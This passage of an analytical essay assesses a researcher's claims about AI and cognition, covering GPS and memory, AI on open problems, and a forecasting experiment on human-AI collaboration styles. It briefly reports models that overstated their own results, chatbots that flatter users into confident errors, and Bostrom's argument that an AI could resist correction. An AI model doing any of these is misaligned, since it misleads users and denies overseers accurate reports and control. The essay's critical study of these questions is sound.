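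Ming's claim about GPS goes furthest beyond the evidence. She predicted that early-onset dementia would rise significantly within 20 to 30 years, partly because of automated navigation, and now says that the evidence has "piled up that it's true". There is some evidence about navigation skill. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) found that drivers who used GPS more had worse spatial memory, and that heavier use went with a steeper decline over three years, but the three-year result comes from only 13 people. *Entropy of city street networks linked to future spatial navigation ability* (Coutrot and colleagues, 2022) found that people who grew up in cities with regular grids did worse at a navigation game, except on grid-like levels. This appears to be the Prague and Chicago comparison Ming mentions.

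Neither study measured dementia. The closest evidence is *Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers* (2024), by Patel and colleagues. After adjusting for age and other factors, about 1% of deaths among American taxi drivers were from Alzheimer's, against 1.7% in the general population. That fits the idea that navigating protects the brain, but people with good spatial memory may also be more likely to become taxi drivers and stay in the job. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* makes a more careful claim, that many people may now struggle to form mental maps. Ming's prediction hasn't come true, but its 20 to 30 years aren't up. Navigating without GPS now and then is still reasonable advice, since it takes only a few minutes.

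### Can AI explore the unknown?

Ming's case for human value depends on people staying better than AI at ill-posed problems. She said in 2024 that AI can't explore the unknown because "AI is history", meaning it reflects what people have already written. In January 2026 she called exploring the unknown "the thing I cannot build an AI to do". By April she was still calling people "the only game in town" for this, but conceding that they are terrible at it too.

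That changed a month later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Erdős conjectured that among a set of points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

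Whether these results refute Ming depends on which of her definitions she keeps. She has said that a well-posed problem is one whose answer people already know, or at least agree on, and that everything of interest is therefore ill-posed. Nobody knew the answer to Erdős's problem, so by that definition AI has solved an ill-posed problem. Her other test is whether similarly educated people would agree. Many mathematicians expected the conjecture to hold, so by that test the problem would have counted as well-posed, even though the answer they expected was wrong.

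Ming's claim that AI is weak at ill-posed problems holds up best if "well-posed" means that the question is clear. Erdős's question was clear, and mathematicians could check a proposed answer. By this definition, an open conjecture is well-posed even if nobody has solved it for 80 years. But the definition leaves much less for people to do, because a lot of important science consists of clear questions with unknown answers, and AI can now answer some of them.

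Results from AI research are more favorable to Ming's view. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results.

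*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgment instead, by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* repeated the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. So general progress between August and November didn't improve models' taste in research.

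Ming's distinction doesn't fully explain these failures. Epoch AI's task had a clear goal and a score, so it was well-posed in the same sense as Erdős's problem, but the models still did badly. Slow, expensive experiments may be as much of an obstacle as unclear questions. Ming told Worth that AI is "structurally bad at" asking questions that nobody has asked yet. The evidence supports the claim that AI is bad at this as of late 2026, but it doesn't show that the weakness is structural, so someone choosing a career now can't count on it lasting for 40 years.

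### Between "accelerationists" and "doomers"

Ming places herself between "accelerationists", who expect AI to solve every problem, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy everything. In 2024 she called AI an "immensely powerful tool", neither magic nor the end of the world. She now says she has "equal scorn" for utopians and dystopians, and that both disdain humanity, because they think people can't be trusted with AI.

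When The Model Health Show's host asked whether to prepare for a war with robots, Ming answered that nobody has any idea how to build Skynet, the hostile AI of the Terminator films, and that people who think GPT is "awake and aware" are fooling themselves. She worries a little about autonomous weapons and much more about people who stop thinking. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines. It's Cognitive Surrender* takes a similar position.

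People who fear losing control of AI have a good reply, because their argument doesn't require an AI that is conscious or hates anyone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal could seek all of them and resist correction. Ming's remarks about Skynet don't answer this. She also cites her experience of building AI for diabetes and refugees as a reason to reject the dystopian story, but those systems were narrow, and the fear is about general ones that can plan.

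Some people inside the industry share the fear. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* that a researcher had quit Anthropic, warning that the company wasn't acting responsibly as AI spiralled out of control. One resignation doesn't prove the danger is real, but it suggests that "disdain for humanity" is a poor explanation for why people believe in it.

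The two worries are compatible. Ming calls AI built only for autonomy "a dead end for humanity", and people who fear loss of control also want limits on autonomy. Somebody who accepts whatever a chatbot produces will supervise AI agents poorly, so passive use would make losing control more likely. The disagreement is mostly about what to do. In her book, Ming opposes slowing AI "arbitrarily" and asks who could enforce a slowdown. That is a fair question, but a slowdown could be hard to enforce and still be necessary.

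### What Ming would change

Ming's policy proposals still mostly address her older concern, power. She proposes that people pool their data in a trust, a nonprofit with a legal duty to serve them, which would bargain with companies for them. She compares it to a credit union and says no such trust exists on a large scale. Members would gain bargaining power only if the trust held data that companies couldn't easily get elsewhere, which is more plausible for medical records than for browsing habits.

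She also wants companies to submit to outside audits, which would confirm that their algorithms do what the companies claim and that they store data as promised, without making the algorithms or data public. Ming points out that financial audits began voluntarily, because investors wanted to know what was in the books, and that the law later required them. But these audits would miss the harm she now talks about most, because a chatbot that promises instant answers and delivers them would pass.

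Her nonprofit's Hybrid Intelligence Index could fill that gap. Ming wants it to show which models lower their users' risk of death, which raise creativity most, and which add most to lifetime earnings. But companies replace their models every few months, so lifetime results would arrive decades after a model was replaced. People also choose their own chatbots, so a model popular with healthy graduates would appear to prolong life even if it had no effect. A more practical version would randomly assign people to different assistants for six months, then test everyone without AI.

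Ming has become more positive about regulation since 2019. In January 2026 she said she believed in good regulation, as long as politicians don't write the detailed rules. She wants legislatures to empower institutions whose experts like the technology and know its weaknesses. Without them, she argues, each company has to make the "trashiest" product because its competitors will. Her proposal fits fairly well with her earlier doubts, since an expert body can revise its rules when companies find a way around them. The body would need to be independent of the industry, which employs most of the experts. It could also check whether AI agents stay under human control, although Ming proposes it for a different reason.

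## Does Ming's forecasting experiment support what Ming says about it?

Ming's experiment only partly supports what she says about it. It fits her main idea, that people who argue with an AI get more out of it than people who copy its answers. But several figures she gives in interviews don't match her paper, and her most hopeful claim is based on nine people.

Audiences couldn't have noticed this at first because the paper wasn't public yet. In January 2026, Ming told Digital Disruption that it would appear around the same time as her book, in mid-March. She released it as a preprint in July, after her Wall Street Journal essay and several of the interviews.

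### How the experiment worked

Ming put 108 adults into teams of three and had them forecast 30 live questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. Nobody knew the answers yet, so no model could have learned them in training. Some teams had no AI, and others used one of four language models. A further group used the Socratic model, a small language model that Ming's team had retuned to ask questions and withhold answers. Each person made their own forecasts, so Ming could score them individually.

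She measured accuracy with the Brier score. The score for each question is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), multiplied by 100. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 4 if it happens and 64 if it doesn't. Their final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 25.

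Ming then sorted the 42 people who had used an ordinary model by how they used it. Automators adopted the AI's answer with little added reasoning. Validators already had a guess and used the AI to check it, usually to confirm it. Cyborgs reasoned back and forth with the AI, each challenging the other. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI’s cyborg problem* that you couldn't tell from the Cyborgs' transcripts who was making the decisions. The Cyborgs would follow a hunch, the AI would bring them back to the evidence, and they would revise the idea and take it further.

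The last column of the table gives the probability someone would have to put on the correct outcome, every time, to get the same score.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | | 3.5 | 81% |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Best model alone | | 4.6 | 79% |
| Average model alone | | 5.5 | 77% |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 68% |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 62% |
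| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 44% |

The Validators would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. In her essay, as quoted by Slashdot, Ming blames chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. That would explain the score, because someone who asks for evidence supporting a wrong guess gets it and becomes more confident, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

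The Cyborgs beat the best model by an average of 0.8 points per question, or 24 points over 30 questions. A forecaster gains about that much on a single question by being certain and right instead of answering 50%. If the Cyborgs shared a lucky guess on one question, it could account for the whole gap.

The average score across the three groups, weighted by group size, is (9 × 3.8 + 24 × 10.4 + 9 × 31.7) ÷ 42, or about 13.6. That is barely better than the 14.7 of people without AI and far worse than the models working alone. An organisation that gave everyone a chatbot would have gained almost no accuracy, and would have done much better using the chatbot alone. So the case for including people depends on finding Cyborgs in advance or creating more of them.

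### Where the public claims differ from the paper

Ming usually describes Cyborgs as rare. In her essay, she put them at 5% to 10% of teams, she told UC San Diego they were about 10% of the Berkeley students, and Worth put everyone else at 95% of users. In the paper, Cyborgs are nine of the 42 people who used an ordinary model, or 21%. Nine is also 8% of all 108 participants, which may be the source of the lower figure, but that total includes people who had no AI to argue with. Lichtenberg presents 5% to 10% as Ming's estimate for the general population. Cyborgs may well be rarer there than at Berkeley, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

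The 21% isn't precise either. If each person's style was independent of their teammates', the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 36%. If teammates always shared a style, so that the Cyborgs were three teams out of 14, it runs from about 5% to 51%. Ming's figure could still be right, but the true share could also be several times higher.

She also says that Automators match the AI, since they submit its answers as their own. But they scored 10.4, nearly twice the models' average error of about 5.5. Over 30 questions the difference adds up to 147 points, which two confident mistakes could produce. People who only copied the answers should have scored about the same as the models, so some Automators probably did more than "copy and paste", either changing answers or asking questions in a way that got worse ones.

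Ming made the opposite error in Worth, saying that both Automators and Validators perform worse with AI than without it. The Validators did score worse than people without AI, but the Automators had about 30% less error than those people when forecasting on an unfamiliar subject within an hour. Relying on the AI may still be bad for someone's thinking in the long run.

Ming's account of what makes a Cyborg also differs from the paper's. In the paper, perspective-taking (working out how other people see things), intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished Cyborgs, but raw cognitive ability did not. Yet Ming gave both Worth and Fortune a fourth trait, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems), which is close to what most psychologists mean by raw cognitive ability. The difference matters to parents and employers because people can practise asking questions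 or admitting mistakes, but nobody has found a reliable way to raise fluid intelligence by much.

Ming has also changed her mind about whether the choice of model matters. In January she told Digital Disruption that "people did better with better AI", although she thought the human side counted for more. She later told UC San Diego that it made no difference whether people used a cutting-edge model or a small open-source one. The later claim rests on 14 teams split among four models, so three or four teams per model. One unusually good team could create a difference between models, or hide one. By Ming's account, the bigger models did better when they worked alone. There are too few teams to tell whether that advantage disappears once people are involved.

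### The Socratic model and the brain recordings

The Socratic model is Ming's main evidence for productive friction. She told UC San Diego that the students hated it and demanded that it just tell them the price of oil, but that twice as many of them became Cyborgs. In Worth, the figure became "more than twice as many".

According to the paper, the share of Cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%. About 30 people used the Socratic model, so the rise amounts to two or three more Cyborgs than one would otherwise expect. A two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.4, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time even if the model had no effect. A study would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 30%, and about 70 in each group even if the true share doubled.

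The Socratic model may still work. It is easy to implement and deserves a larger trial, especially given the Turkish experiment with a tutor that gave hints. But a difference of two or three people is too small to support Ming's claim to Worth that the result should embarrass the field.

The brain recordings are weaker evidence still. Ming used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain waves through electrodes on the scalp, to measure gamma waves, fast activity that she treats as a sign of mental effort. She told Lichtenberg that gamma activity fell by roughly 40% when students handed a question to the AI, like going from "a hard math problem to watching TV". The figure comes from seven people. It compares different people, whose brain waves vary a lot to begin with, so it doesn't show that anyone's activity fell. The comparison was also unblinded, so the researchers' expectations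 could have affected it. Scalp electrodes also pick up muscle activity in the same frequency range, so jaw tension can be mistaken for mental effort.

Ming was more modest with UC San Diego, where she said she had put EEG on "a couple of them". The figure has since been applied well beyond what the experiment measured. Lichtenberg ends by suggesting that getting angry about other people's use of AI is neurologically like watching TV, although nobody in the experiment was recorded getting angry.

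People may well think less hard when they copy an answer. A better test would be to record the same people with and without AI, in random order, and have someone analyse the recordings without knowing which was which.

### Did arguing with the AI cause the accuracy?

Ming sorted people into the three styles after they had made their forecasts. She didn't ask anyone to behave like a Cyborg, so the people who argued with the AI may have been better forecasters anyway. Someone who follows oil markets is more likely to notice a weak argument about oil prices, and more likely to forecast them well with or without AI. In that case, telling an Automator to argue more wouldn't improve the forecast.

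The analysis also treated teammates as independent. Three people who talk for an hour and share a chatbot tend to be right or wrong together, so their forecasts carry less information than those of three strangers. If teammates' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 42 people provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. The nine Cyborgs could come from as few as three teams. Every team also faced the same questions, so one surprising event could raise or lower the scores of everyone who had the same view of it.

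Ming's own explanation makes it hard to defend treating team members as independent. In January she said that her story "wasn't about one person using an AI" and credited teams that had a mix of strengths, such as a couple of very clever people, some with good social skills and some with resilience. If that mix produced the results, it makes more sense to count teams than individuals. Her finding about traits would then be weaker too, because three successful teams are far too few to separate the effects of curiosity, humility and perspective-taking.

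The people without AI may have been easy to beat. Ming wrote that they relied on instinct or on whatever came up in their feeds that morning. A Slashdot commenter suggested letting them do a quick internet search with AI results turned off. That would separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of looking something up.

Ming calls the study a pilot and its results preliminary, although she considers them statistically robust. She is preparing a preregistered replication, which means publishing her hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. There is no public sign of results yet. Preregistration would stop her from choosing the definition of a Cyborg after seeing who did well, but it wouldn't randomly assign the styles. To do that, she could tell a randomly chosen half of the teams to ask the AI for the strongest argument against its answer before accepting it, as her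 own essay advises. If those teams forecast better, that would suggest the habit is worth copying.

### What other studies of people and AI have found

Earlier research would predict the poor average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Ming's models were much better than her unaided participants, so her average result fits this pattern and the Cyborgs are unusual.

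People do often improve on their own performance, however. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One of the two advanced assistants still helped even though it was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates (how often similar events happen). The study was preregistered, and its result is more encouraging than Ming's for ordinary users because participants improved without being selected for curiosity.

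*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) tested an older kind of AI, statistical models that project past figures forward, in a competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned 547 participants to see historical data alone, or to see machine forecasts as well, with or without controls for adjusting them. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only the data. The whole system, which also combined human and machine forecasts automatically, beat a version without machine forecasts. This suggests that people can also add value by making forecasts that a formula then combines with the machine's, which avoids the risk of flattery.

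Prediction markets can also combine human and AI judgments. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had researchers and software agents bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The mixed markets matched or beat agent-only markets in most fields, with exceptions in marketing and education. But each field had only five findings, so one or two results could change the ranking. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, criticized the study for having no main outcome fixed in advance and no estimates of uncertainty.

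Adding AI to a team doesn't always help, even when people stay in charge. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, studied teams checking whether social-science results could be reproduced. Teams led by people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but teams without AI did at least as well as the AI-assisted teams. The participants had relevant skills, which Ming's forecasters mostly lacked.

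The best outside support for Ming concerns intellectual humility. In a controlled experiment, Caplin and Deming (2024) found that among people of equal ability, those with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from AI. But people with low ability gained more than people with high ability, and those who knew their ability was low gained the most. So the trait Ming values seems to help, but the largest benefits went to people she expects to be left behind.

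### How much can people still add?

AI forecasters have improved quickly since Ming ran her experiment. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on Metaculus's own scale. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the 2026 results.

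In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described a similar result on the institute's benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compares new models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where the professionals competed in the same season as the bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

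Top forecasters already use AI to find information. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the open question is how much human supervision the AI still needs. That question is convenient for de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, but it is also the right one for Ming's replication. Her Cyborgs now have to improve on much stronger models, and a person who overrules a good forecast usually makes it worse.

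In January, Ming said that hybrid teams could outperform prediction markets "on a fairly regular basis". By April, she claimed only that they rivalled the market and beat it on certain questions. This fits the paper better, since the Cyborgs' average was slightly worse than Polymarket's. Beating a market consistently is very hard. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the ForecastBench forecasters who had answered enough market questions, all of whom were given the current market price. As of August, 442 had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

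The best model in Ming's study was only 1.1 points behind Polymarket. Unless Cyborgs can beat the market, they could have improved that model's forecasts by at most 1.1 points, and they would have less room to improve a better model's.
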